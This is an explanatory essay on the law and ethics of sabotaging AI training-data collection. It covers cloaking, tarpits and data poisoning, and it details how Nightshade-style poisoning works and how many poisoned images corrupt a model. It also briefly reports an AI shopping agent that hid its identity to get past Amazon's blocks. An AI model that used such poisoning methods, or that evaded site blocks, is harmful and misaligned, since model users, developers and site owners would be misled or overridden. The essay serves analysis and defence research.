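# When is it legitimate to sabotage systems that take your data without consent?

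## What do these tools do, and to whom?

Generative AI models, which produce text, pictures or computer code on request, learn from enormous collections of existing text, pictures and code, mostly taken from the public web. The companies that build the models copy this material in bulk and seldom ask the people who made it. Since about 2023, some of those people have fought back with software that changes what a company receives when it copies their work. The company may get a drawing that the model misreads, an endless run of worthless pages, or code with errors planted in it. Whether this is legitimate self-defence or wrongful sabotage is a question for law and ethics, but the answer depends on what a given tool does, at what point, and to which of the parties between a web page and a finished model.

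The *source* is the person or organisation whose images, text, code or website somebody collects. The *developer* is the company or group that trains a model on the collection. The two rarely deal with each other directly, which causes much of the difficulty.

### From a web page to a model

A page's way into a model runs through five steps: crawling, archiving, curation, training and use.

A *crawler* is a program that automatically downloads a page, collects its links, downloads the pages they lead to, and so on from page to page. Search engines have used crawlers for decades, and AI developers now run their own on a very large scale. *AI Data Poisoning* (Schneier, 2025) reports that Cloudflare, which filters traffic for many websites, counts more than 50 billion requests a day from AI crawlers. Crawling is the only step in the process that a site's owner can influence, by deciding what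 the page contains and, within limits, which visitors the server answers.

Many developers also rely on pages that someone else has crawled. Common Crawl is a public archive that stores copies of web pages for others to download. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) report in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* that it supplies 97 percent of the available documents in Dolma 3, an open training set, and all of those in two others, FineWeb and DCLM. If a site owner blocks every developer's crawler, the site's pages may therefore still reach those developers through the archive. Some large picture collections contain only web addresses, so the developer downloads each picture later, from wherever the address leads at that time.

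The developer curates the raw copies by filtering them and removing duplicates to produce a training set. In the procedure that Graf and colleagues reproduced from published pipelines, software first extracts the readable text from each page and drops the menus. Fixed rules then discard documents that are too short, too repetitive or too full of symbols. A language classifier keeps those it rates more than 65 percent likely to be English, and a last classifier scores the rest for quality. Of the ordinary pages with reader comments that came through text extraction, about 7 in 100 passed every filter. None of the filters checks whether a page is true. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Anti-AI in the Wild*, tested four public pipelines and concluded that they keep or drop documents according to format.

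In training, the developer runs the surviving material, which may total many billions of words or pictures, through the model in small batches, adjusting the model's internal numbers slightly after each batch to improve its predictions. No single page can be removed from the model afterwards, which is why Graf and colleagues warn that undoing the effect of bad data may require training again from scratch. A finished model can also be trained a little further on a small set of data, which is called fine-tuning. Anyone with a few dozen pictures by one artist can fine-tune an image model until it imitates that artist, so the taker may be a hobbyist as easily as a corporation.

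At the use stage, sabotage can affect people who had no part in collecting the data, such as the office workers, students and programmers who use the finished model. Many chatbots also fetch live web pages while they compose an answer, so a sabotaged page can affect the answer without going through archiving, curation or training. In *Poisoning AI Training Data*, Schneier quotes a journalist who put an invented ranking of hot-dog-eating reporters on his own website and saw leading chatbots repeat it within 24 hours. Despite the title, the chatbots almost certainly read the page while answering, because a day is far too short to train and release a new model.

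### Refusing, spoiling, wasting, damaging

These tools differ in what they do to the taker, and the mildest refuse access. In 1994, after crawlers had overwhelmed his site, the webmaster Martijn Koster came up with *robots.txt*, a file that states which crawlers may fetch which pages of a site. A crawler's operator can ignore the file and download the pages anyway. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes the internet's technical standards, wrote in *RFC 9309* that crawlers are "requested to honor" the rules, and that the rules "are not a form of access authorization". Eric Bailey, a site owner who learned that OpenAI had taken his writing, calls the file a social contract in *Consent, LLM scrapers, and poisoning the well* and doubts that it works. To keep a crawler out, the server, or a service such as Cloudflare in front of it, must recognise the crawler and turn it away. Zhang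 and colleagues report that more than a million Cloudflare customers had chosen to do this by July 2025. But a crawler's operator may avoid recognition by changing its name, and Liu, Luo and colleagues (2025) note that few existing measures could resist a rich and determined scraper.

A *cloak* is a small change to an image, hardly visible to people, that makes a model misread the image and so makes the image useless to whoever takes it. Image models work on a numerical summary of a picture's features, and cloaking software searches for slight changes to the pixels that alter this summary a great deal. Cloaking was first used on faces. Fawkes, a program from the University of Chicago, altered photographs so that facial-recognition software would fail on them. *The Great AI Art Heist*, in Chicago magazine, recounts that the illustrator Kim Van Deun found Fawkes while looking for a way to protect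 photographs of herself, and asked its makers whether it could also protect her art. This eventually led to Glaze, which misleads a model about an artist's style. A model trained on Glazed pictures is supposed to imitate that artist badly but otherwise work normally.

*Tarpits* waste the taker's time and bandwidth. The early ones answered unwanted connections as slowly as they could. System administrators built them against spam and, after the Code Red worm of 2001, against programs that spread by scanning networks. Tarpits for AI crawlers generate endless pages instead. Nepenthes, which a pseudonymous programmer named Aaron B released in January 2025, produces pages of random links that lead only to more such pages, and it deliberately delivers them slowly. He told 404 Media in *Developer Creates Infinite Maze That Traps AI Training Bots* that the crawler "is the minotaur that cannot get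 out". OSNews warned that Nepenthes treats a search engine's crawler like any other, so a site that runs it carelessly will vanish from search results.

*Data poisoning* means supplying training data designed to make the resulting model behave wrongly on more than the supplied item. It began in security research as an attack to guard against. The Economist's *Digital poisons* cites a 2017 demonstration in which researchers made a self-driving car's vision system mistake a stop sign for a speed-limit sign. Nightshade, from the same Chicago laboratory as Glaze, made the method available to artists. A Nightshaded picture of a cow still looks like a cow to a person but looks like a car to the model, and enough such pictures are meant to change what the model draws when anyone asks for a cow. For text and code, Poison Fountain provides a feed of material with deliberate errors that site owners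 can pass on to crawlers.

People often discuss Glaze and Nightshade together because both alter pixels, but Glaze spoils a model's imitation of one artist, while Nightshade is aimed at everyone who uses the model. Zhang and colleagues searched 931,640 posts from 25 Reddit communities and found 3,312 that described a concrete action or tool against AI, of which only 151 concerned data poisoning. But they sorted posts by technique, which put most posts about Nightshade, the most mentioned tool, under image cloaking. If they had sorted by intended effect, poisoning would have made up a much larger share. Other tools are designed to combine crawler traps with poisoning. Nepenthes has an optional setting that fills its maze with babble for models to train on, and Miasma connects a tarpit directly to the Poison Fountain feed.

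### Why people disagree about the word "sabotage"

Computer-security firms define data poisoning as an attack. Cloudflare's *What is AI data poisoning?* describes an "attacker" who changes a model's training data to manipulate its outputs. IBM's *What is data poisoning?* uses Nightshade as its example of what "malicious actors" do with mislabelled data. When MIT Technology Review asked AI companies about the artists' tools, only OpenAI replied. Its spokesperson spoke of making systems "more robust against this type of abuse", a phrase that 80 Level, a trade site for digital artists, welcomed as a sign that the tools work.

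People who use these tools reply that they alter only their own work. In The Week's *Nightshade*, Ben Zhao, who leads the Chicago laboratory, compares using Nightshade to putting hot sauce in a lunch so that nobody steals it from the office fridge. His team told MediaNama (2024) that the goal was "not to break models" but to raise the cost of training on unlicensed work until paying for a licence is cheaper. *"Poison pill" could sabotage AI trained with unlicensed images* (Axios, 2023) describes a way to penalise developers "without resorting to a lawsuit". Lawyers use the term *self-help* for protecting or enforcing one's own right without going to court.

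The makers also describe their tools in the language of attack. The University of Chicago's *Nightshade Software User Guide* tells artists that "Nightshade is a poison attack". Aaron B labels Nepenthes "deliberately malicious code". Iocaine's developer presents it, another tarpit, as a defence against unwanted scrapers, but closes the same page with a call to "make AI poisoning the norm". Futurism reported in January 2026 that the people behind Poison Fountain want "to inflict damage on machine intelligence systems" because they think those systems threaten humanity, a reason that does not concern their own property.

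Each side's favourite comparison leaves something out. Cloudflare likens poisoning to adding an ingredient to a car's gasoline so that the car drives poorly. That involves tampering with someone else's tank, whereas an illustrator alters a file on her own website, and the developer takes the file and trains a model on it. Cloudflare's list of routes for poison also includes a tainted supplier, which comes closest to her position, but a supplier has normally agreed to supply. Zhao's comparison to hot sauce in a stolen lunch leaves out the harm to others, because hot sauce burns only the thief, while a poisoned model gives wrong results to users who took nothing. Neither side has its facts wrong. The source alters the file, and the malfunction occurs in the developer's model. Calling this "sabotage" adds the judgment that the person who caused the malfunction had no right to do so.

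Cloudflare's conduct suggests that the security industry does not object to all trickery. Its AI Labyrinth wastes unwelcome crawlers' time by sending them into a maze of generated decoy pages. Cloudflare says it bases these pages on real scientific facts to avoid spreading misinformation, though nobody has shown that this works.

### Four cases

The arguments are easier to test on particular people, and four invented ones will serve, each with a counterpart in real life.

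Suppose an illustrator keeps her portfolio on her own site, where clients find her. Her pictures have ended up in a training collection, and strangers type her name into an image generator to get work in her style. Something similar happened to the artist Kelly McKernan, whose pictures were in LAION-5B, a very large image collection, and whose name the image generator Midjourney offered to users as a style to try. Zhao said on a University of Chicago (2024) podcast that McKernan's income then fell until paying the rent became a daily worry. The illustrator responds by replacing every picture online with a cloaked copy. The cloak changes only her own pictures, so it doesn't affect developers who leave them alone.

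The owner of a small site runs a tarpit, a maze of pages that traps crawlers. So many crawlers visit the site that they slow it for human visitors and raise the hosting bill. 404 Media reports that Anthropic's crawler visited the website of the repair company iFixit more than a million times in one day. The owner puts the maze in a part of the site that robots.txt declares off limits to all crawlers, so search engines that honour the file avoid it and only crawlers whose operators ignore the file enter.

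Another site owner forwards crawlers to a feed of deliberately faulty code. *Discourse Poison Fountain*, a plugin for the forum software Discourse, does much the same. It adds links to every page that human visitors cannot see and that lead to poisoned material, and by default its robots.txt tells crawlers not to follow them. The tarpit owner gives a similar warning, but this plugin doesn't protect the forum's content, because a crawler can copy every genuine page as well as the faulty code. The owner hopes the code will affect the model trained on it, and the first people to notice would be programmers who ask that model for help.

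Finally, a person publishes false medical pages for models to absorb. The pages give confident, wrong advice in the style of a clinic's website, without hidden links or altered pixels, and any crawler can read them. *Distributed Denial of Science* (2026) explains that false material needs no malicious instructions inside it, because AI agents may trust anything that looks like a scientific document, and developers may later scrape the same pages for training. The publisher may be as angry as the illustrator because a crawler took their essays, or may never have had anything taken. Patients can also find the pages directly by searching the web.

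## Has someone whose data is taken for training been wronged?

If a developer does an artist no wrong by training on her pictures, she cannot justify damaging its model as self-defence. People whose data is taken may complain that somebody copied protected work, got round a site's terms or barriers, overloaded a server, used personal data or imitated a style. Different bodies of law govern these complaints, so someone can lose on copyright and still have a good claim for the cost of the overloaded server.

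### Copying protected work

Copyright gives authors control over the copying of their work, and training requires copies. The crawler makes one, the archive keeps another, and the developer makes more during curation. In the United States the argument is therefore mostly about *fair use*, a defence that excuses some copying without permission. Judges weigh the purpose of the copying, the nature of the work, how much the copier took and the effect on the market for the original. Copying for a new purpose, which lawyers call transformative, counts strongly in the copier's favour.

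In the same week of June 2025, two federal judges in California applied this test to AI training. Both ruled for the developer, but for conflicting reasons. In Bartz v. Anthropic, Judge William Alsup held that training on books was highly transformative because the models learned from them to produce new text, and the writers who sued had not alleged that users received copies of their work. He compared their fear of competition to a complaint that teaching schoolchildren to write well will produce rival books. In Kadrey v. Meta, Judge Vince Chhabria rejected that comparison because teaching children to write does not give one person a product that can generate countless competing works. He thought training on protected books without payment would often be illegal, because large numbers of machine-made books can dilute the market for human ones. Meta won because the thirteen writers who sued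 it had brought no useful evidence of that harm. EconoTimes' *U.S. Courts Limited AI Training Fair-Use Rulings to Case Records* stresses that each decision rests on the facts before the judge.

Alsup did rule against Anthropic on one point, finding that it had acted unlawfully by storing millions of pirated books in a central library, which he judged separately from the training. Mills (2026) reports in *AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist* that the company settled for $1.5 billion and that the court approved the settlement in July 2026. The payment is for how Anthropic obtained the books. It didn't get them from the writers' own websites, so nothing the writers could have planted there would have protected them.

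The first US appeal court to rule on AI training and fair use found against the copier, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win*. ROSS Intelligence, a start-up, built a search engine that answered lawyers' questions with passages from court opinions. Skadden's *Court Reverses Itself in AI Training Data Case* (2025) recounts that Thomson Reuters, which owns the rival service Westlaw, refused ROSS's request for a licence to train on Westlaw's content. ROSS then obtained about 25,000 training memos from a contractor, whose staff drew the memos' questions from thousands of Westlaw headnotes, editors' short summaries of points of law. In September, Judge Montgomery-Reeves (2026) wrote for the Third Circuit in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc*, upholding a finding that ROSS had infringed copyright in 2,243 headnotes. ROSS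 wanted to compete directly with Westlaw and used the headnotes for a highly similar purpose, so the use was not fair.

Montgomery-Reeves called the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case", and she noted that ROSS's program was not generative. It returned passages from existing opinions without creating new expression. That difference matters because Anthropic's best argument had been that its models write something new. Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that copyright lawyers expect the parties in pending AI cases to test how far the ruling applies almost immediately. The title of Madigan (2026), *Fair Use Analysis in 'Thomson Reuters' Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*, states the rights holders' view. An illustrator could point out that strangers now use an image generator instead of hiring her, much as some law firms left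 Westlaw for ROSS. But a developer would reply that its model also does many things that no illustrator sells.

The largest test is in New York, where Judge Sidney Stein has the combined cases of the Authors Guild, The New York Times and others against OpenAI and Microsoft. In September 2026 the parties asked him to decide the fair-use question without a trial. *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (Hendrix, 2026) counts 56 briefs from outsiders. *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the publishers assert rights in 10.8 million works, while OpenAI cites a US government brief in support of fair use. The law professor Matthew Sag (2026) argues in *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag* that training is profoundly transformative and that licensing content at internet scale is impossible. The Copyright Alliance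 (2026), a rights holders' group, answers in its brief that robust markets for training licences already exist. If it is right, a developer who takes work for nothing denies authors a sale they could have made, and the claim of harm becomes much stronger.

Companies that make image generators also have a stake in the OpenAI cases. PayAuthors reports in *Amicus briefs pile up on summary judgment in the OpenAI cases* (2026) that Midjourney, which artists and film studios are suing, filed a brief supporting OpenAI. Williams concluded in November, in *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (2026), that American courts had still not settled whether AI firms may train on protected work.

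The European Union's 2019 copyright directive requires member states to let anyone copy lawfully accessible works for *text and data mining*, the automated analysis of large collections. Rights holders can opt out, unless research organisations are doing the mining for scientific purposes. For material on the public web, they must opt out in an appropriate way, "such as machine-readable means". *Training AI on User-Generated Content*, a note in the Texas Law Review, suggests that a plain sentence opting out on a social media page probably would not qualify.

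Courts in Hamburg have ruled on nearly that situation. The photographer Robert Kneschke sued LAION, the German non-profit whose picture collection also contained McKernan's work, for copying one of his photographs from an agency's site whose terms forbade automated downloads. He lost in 2024 and again on appeal in December 2025. The lower court had suggested that an opt-out in ordinary wording might count as machine-readable, because software can now understand it. The appeal judges saw no proof that software could do so in 2021, when LAION made the copy. An opt-out in robots.txt, a file meant for crawlers, is more likely to count. In Europe, that file may decide whether a commercial developer's copy is lawful, and developers have duties to respect it.

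German and British judges also disagree about whether a finished model contains copies at all. In November 2025 a Munich court ruled for GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters, after ChatGPT had reproduced the lyrics of well-known German songs in reply to simple prompts. It held that the model had memorised the lyrics, that this was copying, and that the mining exception did not excuse it. A week earlier, in Getty Images' case against Stability AI, the High Court in London had held that an image model that stores no pictures is not an infringing copy. Getty had already dropped its claim about the training itself because it could not show that Stability had trained the model in Britain. A source's rights may therefore depend on where the developer's computers are. In 2025 a Hungarian court referred a case about Google's chatbot to the EU's Court of Justice, the only court that can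 settle what the exception means for all member states.

### Scraping public pages

American hacking law mostly does not treat unwelcome crawling of public pages as a break-in, though site owners often describe it as one. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act punishes intentional access to a computer "without authorization". In hiQ v. LinkedIn, LinkedIn tried to use the act against a small company that collected public profiles to predict which employees might leave their jobs. The Ninth Circuit, whose rulings bind federal courts in California and other western states, concluded in 2022 that the act probably does not reach pages without a login, because visitors to a site open to everyone need no authorisation that the owner could withdraw.

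In August 2026 the same court considered an AI agent that shops on its user's behalf. Amazon had told the AI company Perplexity to keep its agent away, and the agent got past Amazon's blocks by not identifying itself. The court rejected an injunction against Perplexity, reasoning that the act concerns access by a person and that the agent "is a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". Masnick (2026), in *Ninth Circuit: Your AI Agent Can't Violate Hacking Law. But You Might*, takes this to mean that the user who sends the agent, not the company that built it, does the accessing. That reasoning does little to protect a developer that launches its own training crawler, since no customer sends the crawler. The developer's protection comes from hiQ and lasts only while the pages are open.

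Another possible legal claim comes from the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which forbids bypassing technical measures that control access to copyrighted works. Google sued SerpApi, which scrapes Google's search results, under this law after SerpApi got past a test meant to tell human visitors from software. A judge dismissed the suit in July 2026 but left Google free to file again. Masnick (2026) reports in *Judge Rejects Google's Attempt To DMCA Its Way Out Of Being Scraped* that the judge dismissed it because the test guarded all search results, whether or not they contained protected work, and because Google had not shown that it acted with the copyright owners' authority.

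The illustrator owns the copyright in her pictures, and a barrier on her portfolio would protect little else, so she would have a better claim than Google had if a crawler defeated it. A court would still have to accept that the barrier effectively controls access. Masnick objects to using the act this way at all, arguing that every such barrier puts a toll booth on the open web that shuts out everyone else along with the AI companies it is aimed at.

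A site's written terms protect its data less than they appear to. A contract requires agreement, and a crawler can copy a site without accepting its terms. LinkedIn eventually won against hiQ on its user agreement, but hiQ had accepted that agreement. Some American judges have also held that federal copyright law overrides terms that forbid copying public material. Judge Alsup did so in 2024 when he dismissed a suit by X, formerly Twitter, against the data collector Bright Data. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (Henderson and Lemley, 2025) raises similar doubts about AI companies' own terms, which forbid customers to train competing models on a model's output. No company had yet sought damages or an injunction to enforce those terms.

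### Overloading a server

The tarpit owner has an older remedy, *trespass to chattels*, which protects movable property, such as a computer, from interference. In 2000 a federal judge in California used it to stop Bidder's Edge, a site that compared prices across auctions, from sending its crawler to eBay about 100,000 times a day. The crawler took up only a percent or two of eBay's capacity, but the judge worried that if he allowed it, other companies would do the same and together they could overwhelm the site.

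California's Supreme Court narrowed the remedy three years later. Ken Hamidi, a former Intel engineer, had sent critical emails to thousands of the company's employees, and Intel sued him for trespass to its mail servers. The court ruled for Hamidi by four votes to three, because the messages had neither damaged the computers nor slowed them. Intel objected to what the emails said, but trespass law does not protect an owner's wish to control what passes through a machine. Since that ruling, someone in California whose data is taken must show actual or threatened harm to the system to win a claim of this kind.

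The tarpit owner can show that crawlers strained the server by pointing to the slowed site and the hosting bill. The illustrator with a small portfolio probably cannot, because one polite crawler fetches her forty pictures in a few seconds. Strain is harder to prove when dozens of crawlers arrive at once, some under false names, because the owner must show how much of the load each operator caused. The claim is against whoever ran the crawler, so it doesn't cover a developer that downloads the same pages from Common Crawl, which puts no strain on the owner's server.

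### Personal data and style

A photograph of a face, or a post about an illness, is personal data whether or not it has any artistic value. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires a legal ground for using it, such as consent or a "legitimate interest" that outweighs the person's own. In May 2025 an appeal court in Cologne accepted legitimate interest as a ground, in urgent proceedings, when it refused to stop Meta from training on the public posts of adult users, who had been able to object. But regulators in Italy, Greece, France and the Netherlands fined Clearview AI, which built a face-search engine from scraped photographs. In Europe, then, people who cloak photographs of their faces are responding to a recognised wrong. The United States has no general federal privacy statute, and according to the Texas Law Review note, the last serious attempt to pass one failed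 in Congress within months in 2024.

European rights also have a practical limit. According to the note, when a company deletes personal data on request, the data disappears from its records but the trained model stays the same, because the model holds no copies of what it learned from. The Munich judgment casts doubt on the claim that models hold no copies when it comes to material they have memorised.

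Artists object most strongly to the imitation of their style, but this is the complaint the law supports least. Copyright protects particular pictures, not styles, so an image generator that produces new work in McKernan's style does not infringe her copyright by the resemblance alone. She and other artists sued Stability AI, Midjourney and others in a case named after the cartoonist Sarah Andersen. The judge dismissed most of the original claims but let the claim against Stability over the copying of images for training go forward. In 2024 he also allowed a claim that Midjourney's published list of artists' names falsely implied their endorsement. Neither claim concerns the imitation of style itself.

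### Does consent matter where the law does not require it?

People can wrong each other lawfully, for instance by betraying a friend's confidence, so a ruling for the developers would not settle the moral question. The Texas Law Review note offers two theories of why taking creative work without consent is wrong. One goes back to John Locke, the seventeenth-century English philosopher, who held that people acquire a right to what they produce by their labour. The training set contains other people's labour, and the developer pays nothing for it. The note concedes that Locke was writing about land and food, which one person's use takes away from another, whereas copying a drawing leaves the original in place. The argument from labour also supports a right to payment better than a right to refuse. If the developer sent the illustrator a fair fee, that would answer the complaint, even if she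 still hated her work being used.

The other theory concerns personality. The legal scholar Margaret Radin argued that some property deserves special protection because it is so bound up with who a person is. This can support a right to refuse at any price, at least for diaries, drawings and family photographs, though hardly for a page of product descriptions. Two critics of intellectual property, Oren Bracha and Talha Syed, reply that even if a work expresses its maker, this justifies control over making it, not over what others do with it after publication. The note responds that creators find AI training repugnant and that their repugnance justifies the right. But repugnance needs a reason behind it to justify a right, since a novelist may find a hostile review repugnant and nobody thinks she may forbid it.

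Interviews with 15 queer artists in the United States give some of those reasons. *I Just Don't Want My Work Being Fed Into The AI Blender* (Taylor, Mire et al., 2026) found that these artists understood their work as part of relationships within a community, and saw the making of generative AI as hostile to such relationships. Nine of the 15 disliked generative AI, four were neutral and two liked it, but they were volunteers recruited through social media, so little can be inferred about artists in general. The paper also describes the reaction to an AI-completed version of a Keith Haring painting, posted in late 2023. Haring had left the painting, one of his last, unfinished to represent the lives that AIDS cut short. Many people thought completing it was wrong, even though Haring was long dead and nobody lost a sale. But the offence lay in what one user did with the painting. A system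 trained entirely on licensed pictures could have done the same, so the case is better evidence against certain uses of AI than against training.

A simpler argument is that people publish for a purpose, and doing so does not imply agreement to every other use. The illustrator put her portfolio online so that clients could find her. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum has made a similar point about privacy, using the example that a patient who tells a doctor something has not released it to an employer.

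Defenders of training reply that learning from published work wrongs nobody. They point out that illustrators learn by studying other people's pictures without asking permission. Henderson and Lemley remark that it would be bizarre for a dictionary to forbid readers to use its words in ways the publisher dislikes. A model learns patterns from billions of items, and any one source usually contributes very little. Sag adds that individual rights are poorly suited to harms that, if they occur, fall on creators collectively. If every source had to agree beforehand, at most a few companies rich enough to buy enough licences could build such models.

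Chhabria's objection to the schoolchildren comparison applies here too. We leave people free to learn partly because learning is how they come to think for themselves, and a company can't use that reason to justify training its product. The product may also compete with the people it learned from, at a scale no student could reach. These replies show that training differs from reading, but not that each person whose page went into the training set was wronged.

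The defenders' case is much stronger against a duty to ask everyone first than against someone who has already said no. Asking millions of people for permission may be impossible, but reading a short file before downloading a site takes almost no effort, so the scale of the internet doesn't excuse ignoring a plain refusal. Developers are also in a poor position to argue that a notice on published material means nothing. Henderson and Lemley observe that companies trained on other people's content but now forbid others to train on theirs, and that Meta refused to let Apple scrape Facebook for training. This inconsistency does not prove that scraping is wrong, but a company that expects others to heed its notices owes the illustrator a reason for ignoring hers.

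### If the taking is lawful

If Judge Stein rules for OpenAI and the higher courts agree, the illustrator would have no legal wrong in the training to defend herself against. But OpenAI's permission to copy her pictures would not give it a right to receive something worth copying. The American jurist Wesley Hohfeld argued a century ago that a liberty to do something puts nobody else under a duty to help. A shopkeeper cannot stop a rival from reading the prices in her window, but she may remove them. Likewise, the illustrator may remove her pictures, put them behind a login or publish only cloaked copies. She needs no theory of self-defence for this, since she is deciding in what form to show her own work.

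An owner who feeds crawlers faulty code intends to damage somebody else's model, so he needs a justification. He cannot claim self-defence if the developer has done nothing wrong. If taking the data was legal but morally wrong, that might still justify him, but only if he is confident that it was wrong, and judges and philosophers disagree about that. Locke warned against people judging their own cases, because self-love makes them partial. Whether the owner could also be sued or prosecuted is a separate question.

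Even if developers won every copyright case, the tarpit owner would still have a claim, because the right to copy a page doesn't include the right to bring down the server. A ruling that one company had unlawfully copied his essays wouldn't help the publisher of false medical pages justify them, because the false pages would also mislead the models of companies that had never used the essays.

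## Do altered images protect the artists who use them?

The illustrator may publish cloaked copies of her pictures whatever the courts decide about training, but that helps her little if the cloaks don't work. Many artists have trusted that they do. Glaze and Nightshade, two tools for altering images, have together been downloaded more than 8.8 million times, according to the project page of LightShed, software that defeats such protection. Shawn Shan, a graduate student in the Chicago laboratory that makes both tools, led the work on them.

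### How a cloak works

A part of the image generator called the *feature extractor* produces the numerical summary that a cloak distorts. The numbers, called features, record what the picture shows, where things are in it and how it is drawn. In training, the generator learns which features go with which captions. When a user types a caption, the generator produces matching features, and a decoder turns them into a picture.

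Suppose the illustrator wants to protect a charcoal portrait. Shan, Cryan and colleagues (2023), in *Glaze*, describe what their program does with it. It first compares the features of her work with those of a large set of other styles and picks one that is clearly unlike hers, say Van Gogh's oil painting. An image model then repaints the portrait in that style, keeping the sitter and the pose. Nobody publishes the repainted version, which serves only as a target. The program then solves this problem:

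minimise over δ: D( Φ(x + δ), Φ(Ω(x, T)) ), subject to |δ| < p

Here x is the original portrait and δ (delta) is the cloak, the program's change to each pixel, so x + δ is the picture she will publish. T is the target style, and Ω(x, T) is the portrait repainted in that style. Φ (phi) is the feature extractor, and D is the distance between two sets of features. The term |δ| estimates how visible the change is to a person, and p is the most that the artist will accept. The program searches for a portrait that still looks like her charcoal drawing but has features as close as possible to those of the Van Gogh version.

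To find one, the program starts from the original, works out which slight changes to the pixels would bring the features nearer the target, makes them and repeats the process, 500 times in all. Whenever the overall change becomes more visible than p allows, a penalty reduces it. In 2023 this took about a minute on a good graphics processor and about seven minutes on a computer's main processor.

The repainting limits the cloak's changes mainly to style, because both versions show the same sitter in the same pose. Earlier cloaks such as Fawkes shifted every feature at once and used up the permitted visible change on shapes and positions, which a forger does not need to imitate a style.

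If a forger fine-tunes a generator on twenty such pictures, it learns to associate the illustrator's name with features closer to Van Gogh's style. When he then asks for a castle in her style, he should get an incoherent mixture of the two.

Nightshade runs almost the same search with a different target. The picture x might be a photograph of a dog with a truthful caption, and the target is an AI-generated picture of a cat instead of a repainted version of x. The published photograph still shows a dog, but its features resemble a cat's. In *Nightshade*, Shan, Ding and colleagues (2023) used generated cats because real photographs vary so much that their effects on a model partly cancel out, whereas generated ones are similar and change the model in the same direction.

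### The makers' own experiments

To test Glaze, the Chicago team fine-tuned Stable Diffusion, a widely used open image generator, to imitate four living artists, who supplied unpublished pictures, and many historical ones. More than a thousand artists, recruited through professional networks, compared samples of the imitations with originals and rated how well the protection had worked. They rated it successful less than 5 percent of the time when the pictures were uncloaked and 93.3 percent of the time when they were cloaked. The figure was still 87.2 percent when only a quarter of an artist's pictures were cloaked. The team also tried several ways of weakening the cloak, and none brought the figure below 85 percent.

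These ratings probably overstate how well Glaze works. The raters were artists, the people the tool was meant to protect, and 88 percent of them said they would like to use it. A rater could also count an ugly forgery as successful protection even if the style was still recognisable. The survey is better evidence of how much alteration artists will accept. Over 92 percent would post pictures with the cloak at the strength the team chose, and almost a third would accept a plainly visible one.

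The Nightshade team had a harder target, general-purpose image generators, which developers train on hundreds of millions of pictures or more. Earlier research suggested that a poisoner would have to supply a sizeable share of those pictures. Shan, Ding and colleagues realised that poisoned pictures of dogs have to outweigh only the other pictures of dogs and closely related animals, such as puppies and wolves, because unrelated pictures don't dilute their effect. In LAION-Aesthetic, a popular training set of 600 million captioned pictures, more than 92 percent of nouns appear in the captions of fewer than 240,000 pictures each.

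Researchers trained one image generator from scratch on a million pictures and updated three already trained ones with 100,000 new pictures each, adding poisoned pictures to the training data each time. About 100 poisoned pictures were usually enough to change what a model produced for one subject or style. With 200, each model produced the wrong thing more than 84 percent of the time. Captioning cat pictures "dog" also worked, but it took 500 to 1,000 pictures and was easy to spot.

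For the generator that the team trained from scratch, the number of poisoned pictures needed rose in proportion to the number of clean pictures of the subject and related subjects, and averaged 2 percent of that number. If the same proportion held across all of LAION-Aesthetic, poisoning "alien" would take about 1,400 pictures, which a few hundred determined artists might be able to produce, and poisoning "portrait" would take nearly 400,000. The generators that were already trained had learned each subject from far more clean pictures, yet about 100 poisoned ones still changed them, presumably because the update contained so few pictures. A developer who updates a model with a much larger batch would dilute the poison.

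Poisoning "dog" also spoiled related terms such as "puppy" and "husky", so users could not avoid the damage by rewording their requests. With 300 poisoned pictures, the terms closest to the target failed 96 percent of the time, while distant ones failed 6 percent of the time, about as often as in a clean model. After the team poisoned "fantasy art", the generator also failed on the style of Michael Whelan, a fantasy painter whom the team had not targeted, but it could still imitate Van Gogh.

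When the team poisoned 250 subjects at once, with 100 pictures each, the generator's images became worse than those of a 2017 model, even for subjects the team had not poisoned. This result has attracted more alarm and more hope than it deserves. If the team mixed the 25,000 poisoned pictures with its usual 100,000 clean ones, one picture in five was poisoned, a far larger share than artists could hope to reach in a web crawl.

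None of these experiments tested a company's own training run, with its own filters. Shan told Jon Keegan in *Meet Nightshade* that companies disclose too little for outsiders to know how worried the companies are about poisoning or whether they have found a way around it.

### Breaking the cloaks

Other researchers started to attack Glaze within months of its release. The best-known early attempt, IMPRESS, was designed to restore a cloaked picture's original features. In *A Response to Glaze Purification via IMPRESS*, Shan, Wu and colleagues (2023) replied that it worked mainly on painters such as Monet, whom image generators already know well, and much less on living artists such as Karla Ortiz, whom Glaze was built to protect. They also objected that its designers had measured success partly with software that sorts pictures by genre, which will label even a bad cubist painting as cubist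 and so count it as a good forgery.

Hönig, Rando and colleagues (2024) responded to that criticism by using human judges in *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI*. They protected pictures by ten artists, five historical and five living, with Glaze or one of two similar tools, Mist and Anti-DreamBooth, at the strongest settings. They then treated the protected pictures in one of four ways, using software that anyone can get, and fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on 18 pictures by each artist. For comparison, they did the same with unprotected originals. Paid online workers compared pairs of the resulting forgeries, one from protected pictures and one from originals, and chose the better picture or, in a separate study, the one closer to the artist's style. Workers would choose the forgery made from protected pictures half the time if the protection made no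 difference, and never if it worked perfectly.

With the most successful treatment, the median score was above 40 percent for all three tools. It was about the same for living artists (43.5 percent) as for historical ones (42.2 percent), so the Chicago team's defence against IMPRESS did not hold here. Even against a forger who did nothing to remove it, Glaze was weaker than its makers had reported. Workers preferred the forgeries 30 percent of the time, whereas the team's figures implied 10 percent at most. Hönig and colleagues traced the gap to small differences in the fine-tuning software, which the forger chooses without the artist's knowledge.

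The study covered only ten artists, and its judges were not artists, because most of the artists the researchers approached were reluctant to join a study that would expose the tools' weaknesses. For a working illustrator, though, the opinion of ordinary viewers may matter more, since they might buy the forgery. The researchers also found that a forger who tries all four treatments and keeps the best result does better than one who has the originals, but the comparison is uneven because the forger with the originals got only one attempt.

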